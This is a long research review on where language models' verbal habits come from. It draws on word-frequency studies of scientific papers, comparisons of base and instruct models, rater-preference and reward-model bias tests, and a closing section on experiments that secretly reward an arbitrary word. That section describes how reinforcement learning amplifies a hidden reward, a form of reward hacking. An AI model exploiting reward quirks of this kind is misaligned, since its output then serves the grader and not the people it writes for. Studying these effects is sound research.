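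A longer history gives more reason for caution. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 editions of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. Of 17 published marker words, 11 were more than twice as frequent in 2024 as in 2021 and 2022. The rise was almost as large in papers that never mention language models, so it did not come from authors quoting them. But words in CHI papers had begun to get longer around 2021 or 2022, and the first authors who could have used ChatGPT submitted their papers in September 2023. Some of the excess over a straight-line projection may therefore be an older change that was already speeding up. Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, also found that many of their markers were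 rising before 2023. An older drift could plausibly account for part of a modest increase, but it is hard to see how it could account for the rise of "underscore", which Cokyasar found at 24 times its projected rate.

The habit has also appeared in other languages. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied the method to 398,296 abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026, counting dictionary forms because Korean words take many endings. The verb *sisahada* ("suggest") appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, 4.0 times the expected 5.3%. A plainer verb meaning "look into" fell to a quarter of its expected rate. As a check, Lee ran the same analysis on 2022 and found that no style word exceeded its expected rate by more than 0.7 percentage points.

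Lee estimated that a language model had processed at least 33.0% of 2026 abstracts. This lower bound fell to 14.7% when the word list included only words that three language models had each independently classed as style. Changes in subject matter may therefore explain some of the Korean excess, though not all of it.

Lee found evidence that Korean authors were not just translating English abstracts. The typical traces of translated Korean became rarer as the markers became more common. The Korean shift also appeared in articles whose English abstracts contained no markers, at an estimated 30% to 66% of the rate in the others. Lee also describes a study by Juzek that compared GPT-4.1's writing with human news text in 34 languages. In 24 of them, the words GPT-4.1 overused included a verb meaning something like "emphasize".

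### Falling and rising at once

Reports on 2025 seem to contradict each other. In engineering abstracts, Cokyasar's marker words peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December. Thelwall and Kousha found 30 of their 80 terms less common in 2025 than in 2024. By CHI 2026, only 6 of 17 markers were still at double their starting rate.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that the share of biomedical papers with signs of model-assisted writing rose throughout 2025 and reached 89% in December. Sanger and Maurer estimated the share for civil engineering abstracts at 15.3% in 2024 and 26.9% in 2025.

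Looking at individual words removes much of the contradiction. These are shares of MDPI full texts, from Thelwall and Kousha's counts:

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.0% | 28.6% | 41.8% |

The total for a fixed list of marker words falls when the older markers decline faster than the others rise. In engineering, between the first and second halves of 2025, "showcase" fell 34% and "crucial" 21%, while "robust" rose 32% and "paradigm" 78%. Sanger and Maurer avoid this problem by selecting their words again each year. Their common markers included "employ" and "utilize" for 2024, and "offer" and "demonstrate" for 2025. But words picked because they best separate two years of data will somewhat overstate the difference between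 those years. Sanger and Maurer also compare each set of words with its use in 2022, without projecting earlier trends forward, so any word that was already rising adds to the estimate.

Holzwarth and colleagues measure something different again. Suppose a model has processed a share *β* of papers, and that a word appears in a share *m* of those and in a share *q* of the rest. The observed share is then a mixture:

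$$p = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p - q = \beta\,(m - q)$$

Nobody can observe *m* directly, but it cannot exceed 1, which gives:

$$\beta \ \ge\ \frac{p-q}{1-q}$$

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. Dividing the 17-point gap by the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word gives a minimum of about 25% for the share written with a language model's help. The researchers repeated this for sets of words, counting an abstract if it contained any word in the set, and used the highest minimum as their estimate. In simulations, this estimate came within two percentage points of the true share.

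This method counts a paper once, whether it contains one marker or fifty, so more papers could show some sign of a model while each contains fewer of the famous words. Both sets of reports would then be right. I think this is the most likely explanation, and other measures support it. Cokyasar found that emphatic words such as "clearly" kept rising in engineering abstracts, and cautious ones such as "may" kept falling, in the same months that the markers declined. At CHI, a standard readability score fell further in 2026 than in any other recent year, as "delve" returned to its old level, although Kosch and colleagues treat the 2026 figures as provisional.

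The 89% figure still depends on a straight line fitted to 2018–2022 and extended three years. It also applies to whole papers, where a model may have been used for only one part. For random 255-word passages, the December 2025 estimate was 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods sections.

### Why the lists go stale

In March and April 2024, several research groups published lists of words typical of ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) tracked these words in the abstracts of 1.3 million papers on arXiv, a preprint server. From April 2024, well-publicised words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" became less common, while "significant" kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta had flagged "significant" themselves, but in a less-cited paper, and the word is too ordinary to make a reader suspicious.

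Other researchers had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it, and that writers were removing words that had acquired a bad reputation. Their timing argument is convincing for the start of the decline but weaker for the rest of it, because newer models could have continued what the writers began.

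At least four things can change a marker's frequency, and the mixture equation helps to separate them.

Wider use of the tools raises *β*. If the new users write with the same models in the same way, this multiplies every word's gap by the same factor. Use has grown. In a survey by the publisher Wiley that Cokyasar cites, 84% of researchers reported using AI tools in their work in August 2025, up from 57% a year earlier. But wider use alone cannot make "robust" rise while "crucial" falls, so these opposite movements must have another cause.

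New models change *m*, the rate at which a model uses the word. The best evidence comes from Korean, where the verb for "contribute" dropped from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026, while the word for "mere" reached 12.3%, compared with an expected 1.1%. Lee had five models write or revise abstracts from 2019 material. A Korean model released in December 2024 favoured the words that had peaked in real abstracts that year, which fits the idea that each generation of models favours different words. Publicity is a less likely explanation here than for "delve", since Lee found only one earlier study of this kind on Korean scholarly writing. But Lee tested only five models, and the match is only suggestive.

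Authors can make marker words rarer in print by editing them out by hand or telling the model to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using four listed words, it used them less but did not stop. Editing also complicates comparisons between groups. Kobak and colleagues estimated minimum rates of model use of about 5% for the United Kingdom and 20% for China, but point out that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and removing the unnatural words.

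Finally, people may adopt the words as their own. That would raise *q*, the human rate, which every projection assumes has followed its earlier trend. Geng and Trotta raised this possibility in an earlier paper, *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?* (2024), and compared it to Go, where professionals changed how they play after training with AI. Speech is a good place to look for this effect because people rarely use a chatbot to prepare what they say in spontaneous conversation. Yakura and colleagues, whose study Lee describes, examined hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. After ChatGPT's release, speakers' use of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", rose abruptly compared with an estimate of their use had it not been released.

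Nobody has measured how much authors picking up words from models affects published writing. Kobak and colleagues and Holzwarth and colleagues expect the effect to be much smaller and slower than that of using models directly. Some data are consistent with this. At CHI, "delve" rose from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then was back down to 0.06 in 2026. A word that authors had adopted into their own vocabulary would probably fade more slowly, although embarrassment could make them stop using it too.

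In the Korean abstracts from 2026, only 7.3% of those with a rising marker also contained a plain verb for examining something, compared with 12.7% of the others. The old and new vocabularies thus tend to occur in different abstracts. We would expect this if models had rewritten whole abstracts, and it is harder to explain if authors were picking up one word at a time. But as Lee notes, an author who had absorbed the entire style would leave the same pattern.

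There is also more direct evidence that models alone can produce the change. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study by Mak and Walasek, who compared student reports from before and after ChatGPT. When GPT rewrote the older reports, the new versions showed several of the same differences.

### What the counts can trace

Marker words are very good for showing how widely verbal habits have spread. A few of these habits have appeared in millions of papers, in every engineering category Cokyasar examined and in languages as different as English and Korean. Use of Thelwall and Kousha's terms did not fall on average between 2021 and 2025 in any of the 73 large MDPI journals they compared.

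Marker-word counts are poor at showing where a habit came from. The gap between a word's observed rate and its rate in human writing depends on *β*(*m* − *q*), where *β* is the share of texts run through a model, *m* is the model's rate of using the word, and *q* is the human rate. Counts measure only this product. For example, if authors run 20% of abstracts through a model that puts an invented word in half of them, and people never use the word themselves, it will appear in 10% of all abstracts. It will also appear in 10% if authors run 50% of abstracts through a model that uses it in a fifth of them, even though the second model has a much weaker habit. Editing adds another unknown, because a strong habit that authors mostly delete looks like a weak one that they leave alone.

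Even a perfect estimate of *m* would describe a finished model, or more likely an average over several, because the method cannot separate the influence of different models. The published counts would look the same whether a word's frequency came from pretraining text, SFT examples or a reward. The reasons for attributing it to preference training come from comparisons of the models themselves.

The same problem affects the evidence from other languages. Korean markers would count as spread if developers had rewarded this style only in English, but outsiders do not know what graders rewarded in Korean. The timing does not show whether the style spread, either. In Lee's data, the English abstracts changed in 2023 and the Korean abstracts of the same journals' articles changed only in late 2024. The models may have acquired the style in Korean later, or they may already have had it while authors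 waited a year to use the models for Korean prose.

In its goblin investigation, unlike in studies of published writing, OpenAI knew the model and system prompt behind each response and the rewards used in training. But it reported no projected trend, false launch date or control words, which the better excess-vocabulary studies routinely include. A developer could apply the excess-vocabulary method to its own logs by projecting each word's rate separately for each personality and checking which words departed from the trend at each release. Every response comes from a known model and no author has edited it, so *β* would be 1 and the observed rate would be the model's own.

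## Comparing models before and after preference training

Unlike word counts in published papers, comparing two versions of the same model can narrow down where in training a habit began. Some developers release a base model, which has had only pretraining, alongside an instruct model, which has also had SFT and preference training. Researchers can give both models the same prompts and count the same words in their answers, which no human has edited. If a word is much more common in the instruct model's answers, some part of the later training probably raised its frequency.

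### The words Llama gained

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, considered possible reasons why ChatGPT overuses the marker words. They chose 21 words that had risen sharply in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason, and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. The words were much rarer in arXiv abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ordinary training text was an unlikely source. The words were also not especially common in any national variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on their own vocabulary.

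They then measured how well two versions of Meta's Llama 2 predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. On their measure of surprise per word, the base model scored 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for the rewrites, while the chat model scored 1.05 and 0.89. Only the chat model predicted ChatGPT's prose better than human prose. This suggests that something in the tuning caused the difference, but it could involve any feature of ChatGPT's prose, not just the 21 words.

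A year later they counted words directly. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and had Llama 3.2-3B Base and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct continue the first half. GPT-4o removed repeated sentences and stray comments from the continuations, which left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct. These are some of the words that rose most:

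| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84-fold |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49-fold |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29-fold |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27-fold |

The largest ratios are the least certain because most of the words at the top of the list have a rate of 0.6 per million in Base, which means one or two occurrences in a text of this size. One more "nuanced" from Base would have cut its 84-fold increase by a third or more. The increase for "underscore" is more certain because it compares about 10 uses with about 275. Several of the abstracts were about radar, and Instruct kept to the subject where Base did not, so the increase for "radar" doesn't reflect a verbal habit.

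The evidence for the list as a whole is stronger. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in Instruct's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The list also includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by language models.

But Instruct has also had SFT, safety training and tool-use training, which Base has not. Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most plausible cause because nobody had shown that any of the other differences leads to overused words. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but it is a weak basis for ruling out SFT, which teaches a model to imitate particular texts, including their word choices.

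Prompting also makes the comparison difficult. A request to continue an article suits a base model, but an instruct model treats it as a task and may respond in its assistant style. If the base model is given sample answers to imitate, it may copy their layout too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore tests each base model twice, once with formatted examples and once with the same examples stripped of formatting.

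### Whether raters prefer these words

Preference training can be the cause only if the people who judged answers favoured texts that contained the words. Juzek and Ward first tried to test this in 2024 by asking 201 participants in India to compare abstracts with and without the 21 words. Participants tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the opening sentence. For the remaining pairs, the preference was too slight to distinguish from chance. Juzek and Ward had also told ChatGPT to work the words in, which may have made those abstracts worse.

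The 2025 experiment avoided forcing the words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords, and the researchers gave every version a score based on the earlier counts. If a word's rate per million was *f*<sub>B</sub> in Base and *f*<sub>I</sub> in Instruct, its score was its percentage increase divided by 1,000:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{f_I - f_B}{f_B}\times 100$$

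A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so one "underscore" adds 2.8 points and one "nuanced" adds 8.3. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that contained any of 21 well-known words such as "delve", in case participants recognised them. They built 30 pairs from the rest, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract at nearly the same length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring versions 1.7.

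The researchers recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because developers often hire raters in the Global South. Excluding participants who failed attention checks, answered too fast or stopped early left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the text with more marker words 52.4% of the time.

A chi-square test puts the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance below 1%, but it treats every rating as independent, even though about 135 people judged each pair. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and between texts. Its estimate was again 52.4%, and the published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The preference is therefore only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in eight. The very small p-value reported for the regression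 comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, rather than from 50%. The participants leaned towards the marker-rich texts in these 30 pairs, but it's much less certain that they would do so with new ones.

The result for "nuanced" fits the hypothesis poorly. In pairs where the high-scoring text contained the word, participants chose that text only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that the word had started to stand out, as "delve" had. If so, the people who rated answers for Llama may have liked it before it became notorious. That is plausible, but the experiment still doesn't support the hypothesis for "nuanced", the word whose use rose most steeply in Llama.

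Both studies looked at only one kind of writing, so neither tested for spread. But in 2024 the researchers suspected that raters had judged few scientific abstracts, and that a preference for certain words in academic writing generally had spread to abstracts. To check this, a developer would need to know which kinds of text its raters had judged.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

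A preference of 52.4% seems too small to explain a 29-fold increase, but preference training can amplify it. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a rater choosing text *a* over text *b* depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Solving for the difference gives the log-odds of the preference:

$$r_a - r_b = \ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

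For two outputs to the same prompt, the earlier formula for the best policy under a drift penalty simplifies to:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(a)}{p_{\text{new}}(b)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(a)}{p_{\text{old}}(b)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_a - r_b}{\beta}\right)$$

The number β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving away from the starting model, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. When β is small, even a tiny advantage in reward is enough to justify a change. Because the formula divides the reward gap by β before taking the exponential, small changes in β can have a large effect.

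Suppose that a prompt has just two possible answers, one rich in marker words and one plain, and that the reward gap is 0.096:

| β | Odds of the marker-rich answer multiply by | Its share, starting from 50% | Its share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 0.11% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 0.26% |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 99% | 11% |

At β = 1, a policy that started out indifferent between the two answers ends up choosing the marker-rich one 52.4% of the time, the same rate as the raters. At β = 0.02, it chooses that answer almost always, although nearly half the raters preferred the other. With no penalty, the optimal policy would always choose the higher-scoring answer, however small the difference in scores.

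This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened to Llama. The 52.4% describes whole texts that Juzek and Ward chose because they contrasted, and a single word would account for only part of the gap. If the richer text had six extra marker words that contributed equally, each would add 0.016 to the reward. At β = 0.1, that would raise the odds of using a given word by 17%, and at β = 0.02 it would roughly double them. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and a reward model may exaggerate or miss a preference this small.

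By the same arithmetic, the 46.6% preference rate for texts with "nuanced", taken at face value, implies a reward gap of about −0.136, which at β = 0.1 would cut the odds of such a text to about a quarter. But the word became far more common in Llama. Either Meta's raters had different tastes from the participants, or something other than raters' preferences caused the increase.

### Stylistic biases in reward models

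Outsiders can't question the raters who shaped a commercial model, but they can test published reward models. The RM-Bench benchmark pairs better and worse answers written in plainer or more elaborate styles. In its Easy pairs, the better answer is the more elaborate one. In its Hard pairs, according to *BiasReducer* (2026), the better answer is the plainer one, so a grader has to choose between style and quality.

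The control reward model in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) picked the better answer in 87.6% of Easy pairs and 42.0% of Hard pairs, where style and quality conflict. Guessing would score 50%, so the model followed style more often than quality on the Hard pairs. Much of this bias seems to be about length. A version trained on pairs weighted only by length scored 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard, which reverses the bias instead of removing it. This comparison comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not be stable.

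Fein and colleagues also measured how strongly the five reward models discussed earlier penalize hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This effect is much larger than any Juzek and Ward found for marker words.

Formatting biases are easy to measure because a program can count the features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that mark bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also examines lists, jargon and vague claims. One of its examples turns a remark that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

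Formatting cues such as bold text are easy to count but make poor tracers. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that these cues activate similar internal features in different reward models. Bold text in a new condition may therefore result from that condition's own grader rather than from reward spreading from another condition.

None of these tests replaced one marker word with a plain synonym and compared the scores. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would give more direct evidence about "underscore" than any result about length or hedging. OpenAI's audit of its Nerdy reward didn't include this check either.

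### Habits that base models already have

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes the idea that preference training is responsible. Thirteen models, including four pairs of base and instruct models, wrote 1,000 texts each from 15 essay prompts. Mahapatra counted 24 features, such as headings, lists, punctuation and phrases like "in conclusion", and divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of human text. These are the averages for the four pairs:

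| Model | Base | Instruct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

Since no difference is statistically significant, Mahapatra concludes that tuning does not cause the divergence from human writing. That conclusion is too strong, because a p-value of 0.26 does not rule out a difference, and the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs. One of those three is the Llama 3.2 3B pair that Juzek and Ward used, so the two studies agree on the direction of the change.

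A single feature can also dominate the averages. OLMo Instruct produced headings at about 2,100 times the human rate, which contributes roughly 87 points to its average of 104.6 across 24 features. A test on the average could therefore easily miss a large and consistent change in the other 23.

Mahapatra's alternative explanation still includes two effects that the preference account leaves out. Pretraining teaches a model how people write in each kind of context, and the essay prompts ask for only one kind. Human analyses of remote work or climate policy also contain more headings and formal connectives than the average web page. In addition, once a model has written a heading or the first item of a list, it is more likely to write another. Both effects would make a base model's writing differ from the average of its training text, even without raters.

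The strongest example is "delve into", which a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, used more than any of the other 12 models, at 178 times the human rate. The human rate is poorly known because the phrase occurs only about 18 times in the comparison sample of 30 million tokens. Pretraining text collected after ChatGPT's release might also have already contained phrases common in ChatGPT's output. Even so, preference training on Llama cannot explain why the phrase was already common in the base model.

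Mahapatra also trained small models from scratch with an extra term that discourages overconfident predictions. At the strongest setting, the average ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.78, closer to the human level of 1, but the model became much worse at predicting text, with perplexity rising from 48 to 787. This shows that changes to pretraining can alter stylistic rates, but it doesn't show that pretraining produced the habits of tuned models.

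A broader measure of style shows a very different effect of tuning. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models continue the same human-written openings. They kept only continuations of similar length and ran them through AI-text detectors. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the tuned models' texts. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%, respectively.

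Part of that gap came from prompting, because the tuned models received their usual chat format and the base models received plain text. When Anand and colleagues gave three pairs the same plain prompt, the gap was still 51 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 31 for Qwen2.5 7B and 90 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B is the only pair in which Mahapatra's average fell slightly after tuning.

Both results can be true because they concern different things. Mahapatra compared a short list of features, many of them formatting, with human text of all kinds. Detectors respond to any regularity that separates machine text from human text, including word choices that no list contains. Juzek and Ward counted individual words in a single genre and compared them with the real endings of the abstracts, so their result could not come from the difference between essays and ordinary web text. A base model may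 well write as many lists as its tuned version and still choose different words.

Anand and colleagues also found that much of the style may be a single shared feature of the model's internal state. They used 25 texts across five genres to estimate one direction of difference between each base model and its tuned version, then removed that direction while the tuned model wrote. This cut Pangram's detection rate by 73 to 98 points in seven of 11 models, but barely changed the rate for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Removing random directions had almost no effect on detection in the models they checked. A feature that operates in news, fiction and scientific abstracts could carry a rewarded style from one genre to another. But removing the direction also made the writing somewhat less fluent and relevant, so it isn't purely stylistic.

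### Em dashes and Markdown

The em dash is a simpler case because it is a single character. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) traces models' use of it to Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and bold type common on sites such as GitHub and Reddit. In Markdown, dashes and hyphens often separate parts of a document. Freeburg proposes that models learn to mark boundaries this way, and that they keep using the em dash in ordinary prose because it is also normal punctuation.

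Twelve models wrote essays, first freely and then with an instruction to avoid Markdown. Headings, lists and bold text all but disappeared under the instruction, but em dashes did not always follow:

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | Free | No Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

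In a separate run, GPT-4.1 still produced 3.9 em dashes per 1,000 words after being explicitly asked not to use them. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so a high rate alone is weak evidence of who wrote a text.

This account still leaves room for preference training to have an effect, since Freeburg argues that pretraining supplies the tendency and later training decides how strong it becomes. In the only pair tested, Llama 3.1 8B Base produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words and Instruct produced none in 9,241. Four is a small number, but the Llama instruct models also produced none in the much longer main experiment, so tuning probably removed the habit. If these developers pretrained on similar web text, as Freeburg assumes, the differences between their models must come largely from what they did afterwards.

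The evidence for Markdown itself is weaker. Nobody has trained a model on text with little Markdown to see whether the em dashes go away, and Freeburg acknowledges that the theory can explain both high and low rates by attributing them to tuning. The em dashes could also come from older books, which used many of them. Raters might also have thought that em dashes sound educated.

The choice of human text matters here too. Mahapatra reports that models use em dashes less than people do, at 18% of the human rate on average. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of the models, which works out at about 0.5 per 1,000 tokens. Freeburg counted 4.2 per 1,000 words for the same model. The difference between words and tokens is far too small to explain this gap, so the prompts or the counting rules must have had a large effect. Em dash rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use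 the same prompts and counting rules.

### Finding the stage where a habit enters

The OLMo and Tülu projects publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved after each training stage, so researchers can see when a habit appears.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and found that they agreed to a remarkable extent. Asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. Asked to pick any word, they said "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then put the same questions to the checkpoints and measured how often they gave the most common answer among the 105 models. Because SFT comes before DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), each row below includes the effect of the rows above it:

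| Checkpoint | OLMo 3.1 32B: most common answer | Tülu 3 8B: most common answer | OLMo 3.1 32B: "serendipity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 5% | 0% |
| After SFT | 54% | 22% | 14% |
| After DPO | 58% | 19% | 7% |
| After RL | 57% | 18% | 2% |

Most of the shift towards the common answers happened during SFT. Some of it is just the model learning to answer questions, since a base model may respond to "Name a tree" with something that isn't a tree. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities each checkpoint gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. SFT did not increase that share, but in the 32B model it concentrated more probability on the favourite. The preference for "oak" thus seems to come from pretraining, and SFT made it dominant.

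The "serendipity" habit, by contrast, arose during SFT, before preference training. The OLMo 3.1 32B base model never said the word in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the model's most frequent choice. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a simulated tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity." These examples are a plausible source of the habit, although Parikh did not retrain the model without them to check. DPO and reinforcement learning later made the word rarer.

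These results weaken Juzek and Ward's reason for favouring preference training as the cause, because they show that SFT can introduce a verbal preference. But they do not rule out preference training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the SFT examples for OLMo 3's instruct model come partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which had already been through preference training. A habit that enters OLMo through SFT might therefore have begun with raters at OpenAI.

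It is hard to predict how behaviours learned in SFT will change in later training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed several behaviours that Tülu 3 models had learned from SFT data. During DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage, some became stronger and others weaker, with no clear pattern, but they generally did not disappear. Kou and colleagues' results for "wait" were similarly varied.

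Open checkpoints also can't help explain a habit that open models don't have. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction similar to "not X, but Y" in 12 open checkpoints from five model families. Human writers used it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters. Ten of the 12 checkpoints were below 0.5 and the highest was 1.41, while models available through commercial interfaces ranged from 2.38 to 8.68. Whatever made the construction common in the commercial models is missing or much weaker in these open ones, so finding its source would require the commercial models' intermediate checkpoints.

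## Experiments that reward an arbitrary word or symbol

Researchers who compare finished models rarely know exactly what the graders rewarded. An experimenter can avoid this problem by adding a reward for a word unrelated to the task, then using the word as a tracer by counting how often the model produces it as training proceeds.

Two studies from 2026 rewarded an arbitrary word or symbol, and their results appear to disagree. In one, the rewarded word rose from about 1 in 300 stories to half of them after 45 training steps. In the other, the rewarded pattern became only about 8% to 13% more probable, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning weakens such signals. The studies differ in how often and how strongly they rewarded the marker, and in whether the reward came through a reward model. These differences could explain most of the gap.

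### A hidden reward for one word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) used Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Most of the tasks asked for a short text that followed a list of rules. A text on the benefits of exercise, for example, had to have exactly five sentences, no commas and at least two uses of "energy". A program checked the rules and calculated a visible reward, *V*. The hidden reward, *H*, was 1 if the text contained a chosen word such as "silver" and 0 if it didn't. Training used a weighted average of the two:

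$$R = (1-w)\,V + w\,H$$

The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step. According to Prime Intellect, a run cost $0.64 and took half an hour.

To see whether a word could be too rare to take off, the company dropped the rules, asked for a story about an ancient forest, and rewarded a different word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word at the start | Steps until half the stories had it |
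|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that a habit can be amplified no matter how low its rate, and that rare habits just take longer.

The baseline rates are less precise than they look. They correspond exactly to 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. One story in 640 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%, so "Tuesday" may not have been rarer than "copper" or "ocean".

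In practice, a word must also start above some minimum rate for training to reinforce it. A run of 100 steps produces 12,800 stories, so a word that appears in one story in a million would have about a 1% chance of turning up at all, and training cannot reward a word that never appears. That is probably why "wait" stayed so rare in most of Kou and colleagues' runs from models that lacked it. The experiment shows that a rate of a few in a thousand is enough, which is low for a verbal habit.

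### How fast a rare word should grow

A simple growth law helps to show which of these results are surprising. Suppose that every training step adds the same amount, *k*, to the word's log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of stories containing the word. Then *p* grows in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), and the time it takes to reach 50% depends only on *k* and the starting share *p*<sub>0</sub>:

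$$\frac{dp}{dt} = k\,p(1-p), \qquad t_{50} = \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For "midnight", (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*p*<sub>0</sub> is 63, whose logarithm is 4.14. The word took 18 steps, so *k* is about 0.23. With that value, the law predicts 10.7 steps for "forgotten", which took 11. But it predicts only 25 steps for "copper", which took 45, and 28 for "Tuesday", which took over 100.

The law fails for the rare words partly because it does not account for steps with nothing to reward. If 0.16% of stories contain "Tuesday", 82% of batches of 128 contain no such story, and those batches do not make the word more common. At the start, 67% of batches lack "copper", but only 13% lack "midnight".

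Empty batches explain only part of the delay. If we let the log-odds rise only in batches that contain the word, and refit the law to "midnight", the predictions become 31 steps for "copper" and 43 for "Tuesday", which are still too low. The remaining error probably comes from batches that contain the word once or twice. The law implausibly gives such a batch the same effect as one in which 40 stories contain the word.

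A slightly more realistic law lets the push depend on the word's frequency. In the simplest model of GRPO, where one adjustable number controls the word and groups of rollouts are large, the average push on the log-odds is proportional to the standard deviation of the hidden reward, √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The time to 50% then becomes:

$$t_{50} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}$$

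Here are both laws, each fitted to "midnight":

| Word | Batches without it at the start | Observed steps | Constant push | Push that weakens with rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 0% | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| midnight | 13% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ocean | 55% | 44 | 23 | 33 |
| copper | 67% | 45 | 25 | 41 |
| Tuesday | 82% | over 100 | 28 | 58 |

The second law fits the rare words better and "forgotten" worse. It could also fit "Tuesday" if the word's true starting rate were about 0.05% instead of 0.16%. This is plausible, since a sample of 640 stories would still include at least one "Tuesday" 29% of the time at that rate. The constant push would need a starting rate of around one in ten billion, which no plausible error in the baseline could explain.

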